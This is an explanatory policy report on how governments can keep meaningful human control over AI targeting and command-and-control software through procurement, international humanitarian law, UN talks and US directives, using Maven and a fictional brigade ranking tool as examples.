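# Meaningful human control in the procurement of AI for military command and control

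## What is AI-enabled command and control, and what does meaningful human control of it mean?

Meaningful human control is the standard that people should understand a military system well enough, and have enough time and authority over it, to be responsible for what it does. Campaigners coined the phrase for weapons that choose their own targets. Much the same concern now applies to software that combines sensor data, ranks possible targets and drafts plans, although people still give the order to fire. Armed forces buy much of this software from private companies. To keep a promise of human control, a government therefore needs to have the requirements written down, the supplier's obligation to meet them put into a contract, and the product tested against them.

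Command and control (C2) is the people, procedures and systems through which a commander directs forces. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) cites NATO's definition, which covers the authority, responsibilities and activities of commanders in directing and coordinating forces and putting orders into effect. C2 includes both a headquarters' map display and the rule on which officer may approve artillery fire. Trabucco and Larsen see AI moving from individual weapons into C2 more broadly. In Ukraine, AI platforms turn sensor and signal data into targeting suggestions and supply forecasts. In Gaza, the Israeli military has used a system called Gospel to inform rapid targeting decisions and another called Lavender to help identify combatants.

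### From sensor to strike

The US Department of Defense's Maven Smart System shows where AI enters command and control. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a detailed public account of it. The department founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-integration company Palantir replaced it. "Maven" still refers to the whole programme, including the AI models that recognise targets in images. The Smart System is the platform on which users see the results and act on them.

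Suppose a drone films a rocket launcher beside a road. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, search the footage and put a yellow box around the launcher on a user's screen. An analyst confirms or corrects the label. Armies want help with this step, called detection, because they collect far more footage than they can watch. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of its imagery.

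The launcher may also have left traces on radar, in an intercepted signal and in a written report, each in its own format. Data fusion combines these traces into one picture. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had a version of the Smart System that drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to reporting by Katrina Manson that CSIS cites. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

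When the map shows many vehicles, someone has to decide which matter most, and software can propose a ranking. There is little public information on how Maven does this. CSIS lists "target management" among Maven's functions, but the only ranking it describes is of the aircraft and weapons that might carry out a strike. Trabucco and Larsen, by contrast, describe Lavender as a system that analyses patterns of behaviour and picks out high-priority threats. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, offer another way to set priorities. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that they can take in thousands of detections and find patterns across time.

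Once a user has selected the launcher, Maven proposes and ranks the available strike assets, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the effect through the sensors. A language model can also draft courses of action for the commander. For this, CSIS points to a 2023 Palantir demonstration. It showed planned features in a hypothetical scenario, so it is better evidence of what the company intended than of what headquarters now have.

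Maven has spread quickly. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon official quoted in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs American operations for a region or function) uses it, and the department is extending it to logistics, force readiness and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that a licence opened it to every Marine Corps command from 1 October 2026. The U.S. Army says it automates tasks that staffs used to do on older command-post software. Officers of the Army's I Corps told the podcast War Room (2026) how their headquarters adopted it in six weeks. NATO and Ukrainian forces also use it. Poland's defence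 ministry intends to buy it on terms that keep the data under Polish control, according to Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir*.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

In the sequence above, people pick the target and order the strike, which makes Maven an AI decision-support system. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets itself, using sensor data and preset target characteristics. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (Anews, 2026) explains that its operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. Some autonomous weapons contain no AI, and a drone whose remote pilot makes every decision about force is not an autonomous weapon even if it uses AI. The boundary is still disputed, and *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan,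 2026) treats the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap in US policy.

A second set of terms describes the person's role. A system with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a person intervenes. The French Crotale air-defence system automates the detection and tracking of targets and gives its operator a limited time to override the sensor that the software has chosen. Which label applies can depend on a setting. The Turkish company STM makes the Kargu-2, a small drone that hovers and then dives into its target. Before a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used the drone autonomously, STM advertised it as having "both autonomous and manual modes". In 2021, STM insisted that an operator fully performs the drone's missions. A buyer who reads "human in the loop" in a brochure therefore needs to know whether the product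 has another mode and who can switch it on.

A tool that only ranks targets can still influence the decision to attack, because officers work from its list. If the detector misses a vehicle, the vehicle is not on the list and nobody considers it. If the software ranks a vehicle fortieth, officers consider it only if they have time to read that far. An officer who doubts the first entry will probably check it on the same platform, against the same fused data. Officers also have fewer other systems to check. The Pentagon's AI chief told a conference that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems.

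People also have a long record of approving what machines propose. In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, Bode (2025) examines air-defence systems, which have had automated functions since the 1960s and keep a person in or on the loop. Automation turned their operators from active controllers into supervisors, who had little to do until they suddenly had to act. They struggled to follow what these complex systems were doing and often had only a couple of seconds to decide. Bode counts these difficulties among the factors in the downing of three civilian airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and in two cases of friendly fire in Iraq in 2003.

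The comparison with a headquarters is imperfect because a missile crew has seconds to decide, while a staff planning tomorrow's strikes may have hours. But the cases do show that a person can have the formal power to say no without the means to use it well. More time helps only if the officer uses it to examine evidence that could change the decision.

### Three formulas for human control

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on legal review of new weapons, brought the term "meaningful human control" into use in 2013, when it demanded such control over individual attacks. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes developed the idea in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper the group prepared for UN talks. They started from the premises that a machine applying force without any human control is unacceptable,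 and that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, is not in control in any substantive sense. They concluded that meaningful control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the system, the aim and the setting; time to judge and intervene; and accountability afterwards. Roff and Moyes were writing about weapons, but their second premise closely describes the main worry about decision support.

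The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. States took up the concern more readily than the phrase "meaningful human control". Bode finds related wording in guiding principles from the UN expert group, which refer to the quality of "human-machine interaction", in a 2023 summit declaration on human oversight, and in a US-led political declaration on oversight by senior officials. Governments agree that some human control is necessary but have not settled how much is enough. In Bode's view, militaries have been settling this in practice, because each system that states field with a small human role helps make such a role look normal. If she is right, states set the standard for human control, as well as apply it, when they buy these systems.

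A formal answer is at least two years away. In November 2026, the treaty's members gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons but did not decide whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Lethal autonomous weapons do not include tools that only recommend targets.

The United States uses different wording. DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Judgment differs from control because a commander can exercise it by deciding to release a weapon in a certain area for a certain period, then have no control over the weapon while it operates. The wording therefore does not require a person to approve each target, and what counts as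 "appropriate" can vary with the weapon and the circumstances. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so it does not clearly apply to a separate program that ranks vehicles.

Britain keeps the idea of meaningful human control and says that people exercise it through "context-appropriate human involvement". The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, safe, responsible* allows a person to supervise a system in real time or to set its operating limits beforehand. That flexibility is sensible for a ship's missile defence, where nobody could approve each shot in time. But "involvement" is a weak word, because an officer can be involved in a decision without being able to change it. The phrase also leaves open who decides what involvement is appropriate in a given context.

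Article 36's wording is the most demanding of the three because it covers the quality of a person's understanding and power, not just the person's presence. But like the other two, it sets no threshold. People who accept it can still disagree on whether the control must cover every attack or only the system as a whole, and on how much an officer must understand before control becomes "meaningful". A software company could not work out from any of the three formulas how many seconds an officer needs or what evidence the screen must show.

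### From a principle to a contract

The purchase has to supply those details. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divide a typical procurement cycle into six phases:

1. assessment of operational requirements
2. specification of technical requirements
3. exploration of supplier options and solicitation of tenders
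4. evaluation, negotiation and selection
5. contract and delivery management
6. review

In a fictional case that illustrates the phases, a brigade headquarters in charge of some 4,000 soldiers wants a tool that ranks vehicles as possible targets. The tool will read drone video, radar tracks and scouts' reports, and list the most important vehicles first. A targeting officer will review the list, and the commander, or a deputy with delegated authority, will approve any strike. The artillery will fire through a separate system that is not connected to the tool.

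In the first phase, the brigade states its problem: its analysts cannot get through all the video. Goussac and Boulanin say it should also ask then whether it needs AI at all, since more analysts or fewer drones might be enough. In the next five phases, it writes technical requirements, looks for suppliers and invites bids, compares the offers and negotiates, manages the contract and deliveries, and reviews the results of the purchase. These phases follow one another when the brigade buys a tank, but they often overlap when it buys AI. The supplier may retrain the model while the brigade is already using it, and a requirement written in the second phase may need rewriting in the fifth, when the brigade is managing the contract.

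Purchasing is also getting faster. According to Defense One, the Pentagon's AI chief said that newer purchasing routes had cut the time needed to select a vendor "from months to single-digit days", although the whole process, from first announcement to permission to operate on military networks, could still take 18 months. A buyer that chooses a vendor within days has little time to work out what human control should mean for the product, unless it did that work beforehand.

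That work consists of turning principles into requirements and requirements into contract terms. A principle states an aim, for example that personnel should adequately understand what the system tells them. Nobody can test that sentence as it stands. A testable requirement names something that an evaluator can observe, and a level that counts as a pass. The brigade might require that the tool show, for every vehicle on the list, the images and reports behind its rank and the age of the newest one. It might add a trial in which its own officers review 200 entries, 30 of them deliberately wrong, and must reject at least 27 of the 30. (The numbers are invented; a real buyer would have to defend its own.)

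A contract term assigns a duty and sets a consequence for failing to meet it. For example, it might require the supplier to hand over its test data and support a repeat of the trial after every model update, and let the brigade refuse an update that fails. Without such a term, the brigade could discover that its officers no longer catch the errors and have no way to make the supplier act. The term also needs a measurable requirement, or the two sides would end up arguing over what "adequately" means. Goussac and Boulanin emphasise the contract because it determines what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who answers for which failures. They also warn that safeguards a buyer leaves out of the specification may be hard to add later.

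A trial can measure only a proxy for human control. Officers who reject 27 wrong entries in a quiet training room might reject far fewer at night, after two days without sleep, with half the sensors jammed. The brigade can make its trial harsher, but the result will still be a proxy. It is unclear how many real buyers turn the principle into a test at all. Goussac and Boulanin reviewed public documents, interviewed officials and held a closed workshop, and still found it difficult to establish how states apply their commitments in their faster purchasing procedures.

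## Which international rules and commitments bind a state that buys military AI?

International law contains few rules on how a state should buy arms. Goussac and Boulanin list some general duties, such as the UN anti-corruption convention's requirement for transparent and competitive procurement, and bans on acquiring certain weapons, including chemical weapons and cluster munitions. The key duty for military AI is to check the legality of a new weapon before using it. The rules on attacks bind commanders whatever tools they use. Governments have also made political promises about military AI, which cover more kinds of system but have no legal force.

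### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", break the protocol or any other international law that applies to that state. Because the article covers acquisition, a state that imports a finished product must make its own determination. The article puts no duty on the supplier, so a buyer that needs the supplier's test results for its review should require them in the contract.

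Some weapons are unlawful however a force uses them, for example because nobody can aim them at a specific target. Many more are lawful in some conditions and unlawful in others. Suppose a review finds that the brigade's ranking tool distinguishes military lorries from ambulances well in daylight but badly at night. The reviewers could approve it for daytime use only, and the brigade would then need to include that limit in its training and in the software's settings.

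More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, France and China. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not, so the treaty does not oblige them to conduct reviews, though the United States does so under its own policy. Some lawyers argue that every state must review its weapons anyway, because it could not otherwise be sure of obeying the rules on their use. Türkiye tried to avoid that interpretation at UN talks on autonomous weapons in September 2026. According to a UN transcript, its delegate said that each state is to conduct reviews according to its own obligations, and that by accepting the text Türkiye did not acknowledge any settled customary law (unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty).

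It is also unclear whether Article 36 covers decision support. The protocol does not define "weapon", "means" or "method", and Goussac and Boulanin point out that some military AI may be none of these. One argument for excluding the brigade's tool is that it informs attacks but applies no force. If everything that informs an attack counted as a means of warfare, lawyers would also have to review maps, binoculars and weather forecasts.

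The case for including it starts from the word "method", which commonly refers to how a force fights, not to its equipment. A headquarters that picks its targets from a machine's ranking fights differently from one that does not. A faulty ranking can also lead a battery to fire at the wrong vehicle, just as a faulty gunsight can. This argument is stronger for software more directly connected to weapons. Maven's users can order a strike from the same screen on which the software proposed the weapon, so it is hard to separate the information tool from the weapon system. The brigade's tool has no connection to the guns and is more like binoculars, although it also chooses what an officer looks at first.

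"New" is just as unclear, because suppliers keep changing their software after delivery.

A buyer can avoid the dispute by reviewing the tool anyway, and Ukraine reportedly does something similar. Its military units can buy directly from Brave1, a state-run marketplace with over 1,000 products, including AI surveillance and intelligence systems as well as drones. According to Goussac and Boulanin, products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review before Brave1 will fund or market them. Few details of the review are public, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough it is.

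### What the law requires of the person who decides

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs an attack whether or not the AI tool used in it counts as a weapon. An officer who fires on a vehicle from the tool's ranked list has the same duties as one who fires because a scout radioed in the vehicle's position. Even a tool that falls outside Article 36 must therefore allow its users to meet those duties.

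Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives, and never civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A lorry that carried rockets yesterday might carry refugees today, so the officer needs to know how old the evidence is as well as how the software has classified the lorry. The protocol requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. If a tool shows a 60 percent match as a plain label, the officer cannot see from the label that there is doubt to act on.

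The proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Even if software can estimate how many people are in a building, it cannot easily determine whether the harm would be excessive, because lives and military advantage have no common unit and the advantage depends on the commander's plan. The brigade's tool ranks vehicles by military importance, but the comparison also requires an estimate of civilian harm. A vehicle at the top of the list may be parked beside a full apartment block, and the officer will have to learn that from another source unless the brigade's specification required the tool to show it.

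Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The duty covers planners as well as commanders, so the brigade's targeting officer cannot leave verification to whoever signs the order. "Feasible" usually means practicable in the circumstances, so a crew under fire can check less than staff planning the next day's attack. Better tools can make more checking feasible. An officer who could have called up a new drone image in ten seconds, but did not, will find it hard to argue that there was no time.

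No treaty sets an error rate above which relying on software becomes unlawful, or a minimum time for reviewing a target. Lawyers generally ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available. That test is a sensible way to judge a person, but it is of limited help to a buyer writing a specification.

In the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, proposes a way to fill the gap. The buyer would break IHL down into verifiable criteria and exclude any product that fails them. Explainability, traceability, robustness and auditability would earn a bidder extra points, giving companies a commercial reason to invest in them. For decision support, though, some explainability seems to belong among the mandatory criteria, because an officer who cannot find out why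 the tool picked a vehicle may be unable to verify the target and so unable to use the tool lawfully. If explainability only earns points, an opaque product could still win on speed or price.

### Political commitments

Most of the political commitments apply to military AI in general, so they cover decision support whether or not it counts as a weapon. More than 50 states have endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy of 2023. These states undertake, among other things, to conduct legal reviews, to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and to train personnel to understand a system's limits and avoid automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt). The declaration has no mechanism for verifying compliance.

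States have also discussed military AI at a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the 2024 summit in Seoul, about 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a Blueprint for Action that calls for appropriate human involvement in the development, deployment and use of military AI. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the closing document, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

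The Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI Enabled Weapon Systems dates from the AI Action Summit of February 2025. Its signatories promise not to let an autonomous weapon make life-and-death decisions completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. It addresses human control more directly than the other texts do, but its focus on weapons makes it less useful to the buyer of a ranking tool.

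In 2021, NATO's members adopted six Principles of Responsible Use for AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They kept these principles when they revised the alliance's AI strategy in 2024. NATO uses "governability" to mean that people can detect unintended behaviour in a system and disengage or deactivate it.

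Goussac and Boulanin compared nine sets of principles from 2019 to 2025: the four international texts above, a European Parliament resolution, and national documents from France, the United States, Britain and Japan.

| Principle | Documents that include it, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Reliability, safety and security | 8 |
| Traceability, explainability and understanding | 8 |
| Responsibility and accountability | 7 |
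| Effects on humans, equitability and bias mitigation | 6 |
| Lawfulness | 5 |
| Governability | 4 |
| Human role | 3 |

It is surprising that the human role comes last, given how much of the public debate concerns human control. This is partly because Goussac and Boulanin discuss human control over the use of force under responsibility and accountability, and disengaging a system under reliability. The counts are also rough, since their text attributes human responsibility to every framework while their table omits it from two. The counts therefore do not show that six of the nine documents are indifferent to human control.

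Still, the label can affect what a state buys. Accountability establishes who answers for a bad strike, but it does not guarantee that this person could have prevented it. A ministry could satisfy the accountability principle on paper by naming a responsible commander, yet give that commander software that nobody in the headquarters can question or switch off. A specification that covered only the most common principles could easily leave out the power to intervene.

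Goussac and Boulanin also say that, to meet the commitments, a state should make clear who is responsible for each purchasing decision and have its own evaluators, or trusted outside ones, test suppliers' claims. The testing is probably the expensive part. A ministry that has promised reliability and bias mitigation but cannot run a test has to take the supplier's word that the system meets those promises. As a first step, they recommend that procurement policies refer explicitly to the commitments, which suggests that some do not yet do so.

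### European Union rules

The EU has the most detailed AI law of any major buyer, but that law, the AI Act, does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The legislators explained in the preamble that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force and in other military activities. So the rules that apply to the buyer are those of IHL, which sets no technical standard.

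The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a company markets the same product to armies and police forces, the Act applies to that product, and the rules for high-risk systems may require the company to produce documentation that a military buyer could also request. An army can also copy parts of the Act into a contract. The article on human oversight would be a natural choice, because it requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it.

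The 2021 regulation governing the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint defence research and development, bars funding for the development of lethal autonomous weapons without "the possibility for meaningful human control" over the selection and engagement of targets in strikes against humans. The phrase rarely appears in binding law, but the condition is narrow. It requires only that control be possible, does not cover strikes on objects, and allows funding for early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures. It also applies only to development projects that seek EU money, so a state that buys a finished ranking tool from its own budget does not have to meet it.

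### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

A new treaty could in principle fill gaps in existing law. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), records that the UN Secretary-General recommended in 2023 that states conclude one by 2026. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with IHL, and would regulate all other autonomous weapons. An expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has worked on the subject since 2017.

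Support for negotiating a treaty has grown. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that 42 states issued a joint statement at the group's September 2025 session saying they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft. A year later, 76 states favoured moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and the convention's Review Conference took it up in November.

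Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, asked the conference to open negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked the proposal. The conference agreed on the two-year mandate instead. Anews reports that the expert group may recommend making the result a binding protocol, but the states would also have to agree to that by consensus.

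The opponents accept human control in principle. Russia's delegate called it an important means of ensuring compliance with IHL at a preparatory meeting in September, but said that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States sought flexibility on human judgment in the expert group's text. If each state may choose its own form of control, a supplier's obligations will depend almost entirely on the state that buys the system.

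The drafts do not cover software that only advises. The *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft by the expert group (GGE on LAWS), defines the systems it covers as those that can identify, select and engage a target, and the brigade's tool cannot engage targets.

Many of the draft's measures would still suit the tool. Under the draft, states should test systems in realistic simulations, reduce bias in data sets, guard against automation bias and provide interfaces that people can understand. A buyer could use these measures in a specification, though the group changed the text before adopting it. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version affirms the need for human control and judgment but drops references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. A purchasing office has the most influence over those stages and qualities.

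Türkiye's delegate added a reservation that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. A buyer importing such systems will have to negotiate for any of these it needs for its own legal review.

An upgrade could bring a decision-support tool within the definition. The chair of the expert group explained shortly before the report was adopted that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its primary function or what it was designed for. Suppose the brigade later links its tool to the artillery's fire-control system, and the combined system could select a vehicle and fire without approval. On the chair's reading, it would count as an autonomous weapon even if the brigade always kept the approval step switched on.

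The chair also distinguished between a category of targets, within which the weapon itself finds something to attack, and a specific group that the people planning or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined". The definition covers a weapon that searches an area for any rocket launcher, but apparently not one that officers send against a particular formation they have identified. Officers may well find that formation on a machine-generated list, and the chair did not say how closely they must examine the list before the choice counts as their own.

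## How do national rules carry human control into a purchase?

National rules for buying military AI differ in which systems they cover, whose approval they require, and how easily officials can set them aside. The strictest American procedure applies only to certain weapons. Britain's main directive covers nearly all AI in defence, including software that ranks targets, but leaves much more to the judgment of the people who run each project.

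### The US directive on autonomous weapons

DoD Directive 3000.09 dates from 2012. Its ten-year term ran out at the end of 2022, and by then some department leaders treated it as a barrier to developing autonomous systems, according to Lawfare. The department issued a new version in January 2023, mainly to make the rules clearer. DoD ManTech, a Pentagon website on manufacturing technology, quotes an official who called it "a clarification, not a major change".

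Under the directive, an autonomous weapon selects its own targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive requires appropriate levels of human judgment for both kinds, but a senior review only for autonomous weapons.

Senior officials carry out that review twice. Before formal development starts, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before it enters service, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering in the review. Among other things, the reviewers check that the design allows for human judgment and that the weapon will stop, or prompt its operator for new instructions, if it cannot finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended.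 Since 2023 a working group has prepared the papers for them, but Breaking Defense reports that the senior reviewers still make the decision.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the review. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt only if it has no autonomous mode, so the buyer of a drone like the Kargu-2 would have to check every setting, including those its operators never use. Supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against a sudden or massed attack are also exempt, as are autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers.

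The deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", though not the legal review. In 2019, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. That could mean that no program had combined enough autonomy and lethality to require it, or that officials had granted waivers to those that did, in which case the procedure had failed for the first weapons it was written to cover. The statement is also several years old.

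The brigade's ranking tool would probably never reach these officials. The directive mentions software that points out potential targets to an operator and ranks them by priority, but it treats these as functions of a semi-autonomous weapon system, and the brigade's tool is separate from its guns. Even if a lawyer counted the tool and the guns as one system, that system would be semi-autonomous, because an officer selects each target. It would then fall under the general duty to allow for human judgment but would not need the senior review.

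### The rewrite ordered in 2026

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to issue it and requires annual reviews after that. The update must "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and fit the administration's wider policy, which favours both faster adoption and AI that people can control. The order does not specify whether the new directive should require more human judgment or less.

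The deadline passed on 3 September. No new text appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the department has issued one or what it changed. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the directive at the centre of an argument in Washington over whether the government has adequate safeguards for using AI in bombing. In July, Tan wanted the department to update its definitions without overhauling them. Until a new text appears, suppliers can design only for the 2023 version.

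NSPM-11 also sets its own standard, which covers the brigade's tool. National security agencies must ensure that all the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A headquarters could meet this modest standard by noticing after a strike that the tool had mistaken a bus for a troop carrier, and then correcting the software. Article 36's version of human control would require an officer to have had a fair chance of noticing the mistake before the strike. Nobody outside the government can enforce the memorandum in court, because it creates no legal rights.

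The same memorandum revoked President Biden's 2024 order on AI in national security and the guidance attached to it. It also gave officials 90 days to write a new governance policy for AI in national security systems. Programs that began under the old guidance may therefore have to rewrite some of their requirements.

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, which sets out how US forces decide what to fire at, while the directive was still awaiting its update. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes the version officials approved in April 2026. A new chapter on the future describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions (in the loop) to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (on the loop). The doctrine also warns that AI-enhanced decisions raise serious moral and legal dilemmas and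 need unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not provide any.

A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both accounts can be true, since the official was describing current practice and the chapter concerns the future. But a system bought now may stay in service for many years, and staff who write requirements usually try to match how their forces expect to fight. A program office that expects AI to initiate actions might well ask for a setting that allows it. Suppliers cannot easily check what the doctrine requires of them, because the latest public version dates from 2018.

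### US principles for all military AI

The department's AI principles cover more systems than the directive does. In February 2020 it adopted five principles, under which military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under the principle of responsibility, personnel should exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use. The wording resembles the directive's, but the principle applies to ranking tools as well as missiles. However, the principles neither name anyone who must approve a purchase nor set a penalty for ignoring them.

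A 2021 department memo added six tenets for putting the principles into practice, which stress oversight, verification and monitoring. The department's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* of June 2022 proposed standard contract language for AI. The clauses would let the government test a product independently and obtain a remedy if it could not use the product in line with the principles. They would also cover training, documentation, performance monitoring and data rights.

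Clauses like these would give the brigade much of what it needs. A right to independent testing would let it run its trial of 200 entries on the delivered product, and data rights would let it investigate the mistakes. It is unclear whether the department finished the clauses or how many contracts contain them.

A survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, gives some evidence of what happens in practice. Published in October 2026, it covered officials responsible for ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the six tenets. But four said their project's requirements were not "aligned with Responsible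 AI tenets", and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

The answer about requirements is the more worrying one, because a safeguard missing from the requirements is unlikely to appear in the contract or the acceptance test. But it calls for caution, because some of the projects were in their early stages and their teams may still add what is missing. Ten projects out of more than 300 also cannot show how common the problem is, and officials were describing their own work.

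Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said people at the department understood that the tenets were important, but that a memo is "not a department instruction". The team meant to teach the tenets had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, and GAO thought the department was unlikely to fill the rest. A program manager may therefore have trouble getting help to turn "governable" into a line of a specification.

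### Faster buying in the United States

The department's purchasing orders of 2026 are mostly about speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January calls for "an 'AI-first' warfighting force". It directs the department to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and directs buyers to treat a vendor's ability to keep up that pace as a primary criterion. To repeat its trial for every new model, the brigade would have to find the officers, run the trial and study the results within those 30 days. In June, NSPM-11 gave the department 120 days to change its procurement processes so that it can quickly take on advanced models from several vendors.

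The January memorandum also requires contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use". This term stops suppliers from imposing their own limits, but the department's directives and the law of armed conflict still apply to the people who use the product. But Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the order implied the department would reassess its earlier restraints. A new team can waive internal requirements not set by statute. The ethical principles and the tenets are policy, so Hegseth or a later secretary could change them without asking Congress.

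More recent orders apply the same pattern to particular kinds of equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September on defences against drones. Under the memo, lawyers should complete the legal review of a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. Systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force in charge. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system.

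These rules make sense for a jammer that protects a base from drones, because people could die during a delay and the jammer itself is unlikely to kill anyone. They would suit targeting software less well, because a wrong entry on the brigade's list could kill civilians, and reviewers might need more than ten days to find out which vehicles the tool confuses. The memo covers only counter-drone systems, but it shows how a department can shorten a review without abolishing it.

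Two days later, Hegseth told the office in charge of unmanned systems to develop a new way of buying autonomous equipment. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the process is meant to connect operators, developers and manufacturers and to emphasise rapid testing and fielding. Involving operators could help human control. A targeting officer who tries an early version could point out, for example, that the screen hides the age of an image, while the developers can still change it cheaply. This will depend on whether anyone asks the operators about more than speed.

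### What Congress has added

Congress has mostly demanded information from the defence department. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, so members may learn of a change before suppliers do. The fiscal 2025 act requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2026 act appears to require notice of waivers as well, which would let the committees see how often the department waives the senior review for "urgent military need".

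These duties help Congress supervise the directive, but they leave the department to decide what level of human judgment is appropriate. Like the directive, they focus on weapons, so nobody has to tell Congress when a headquarters starts taking its targets from a ranked list.

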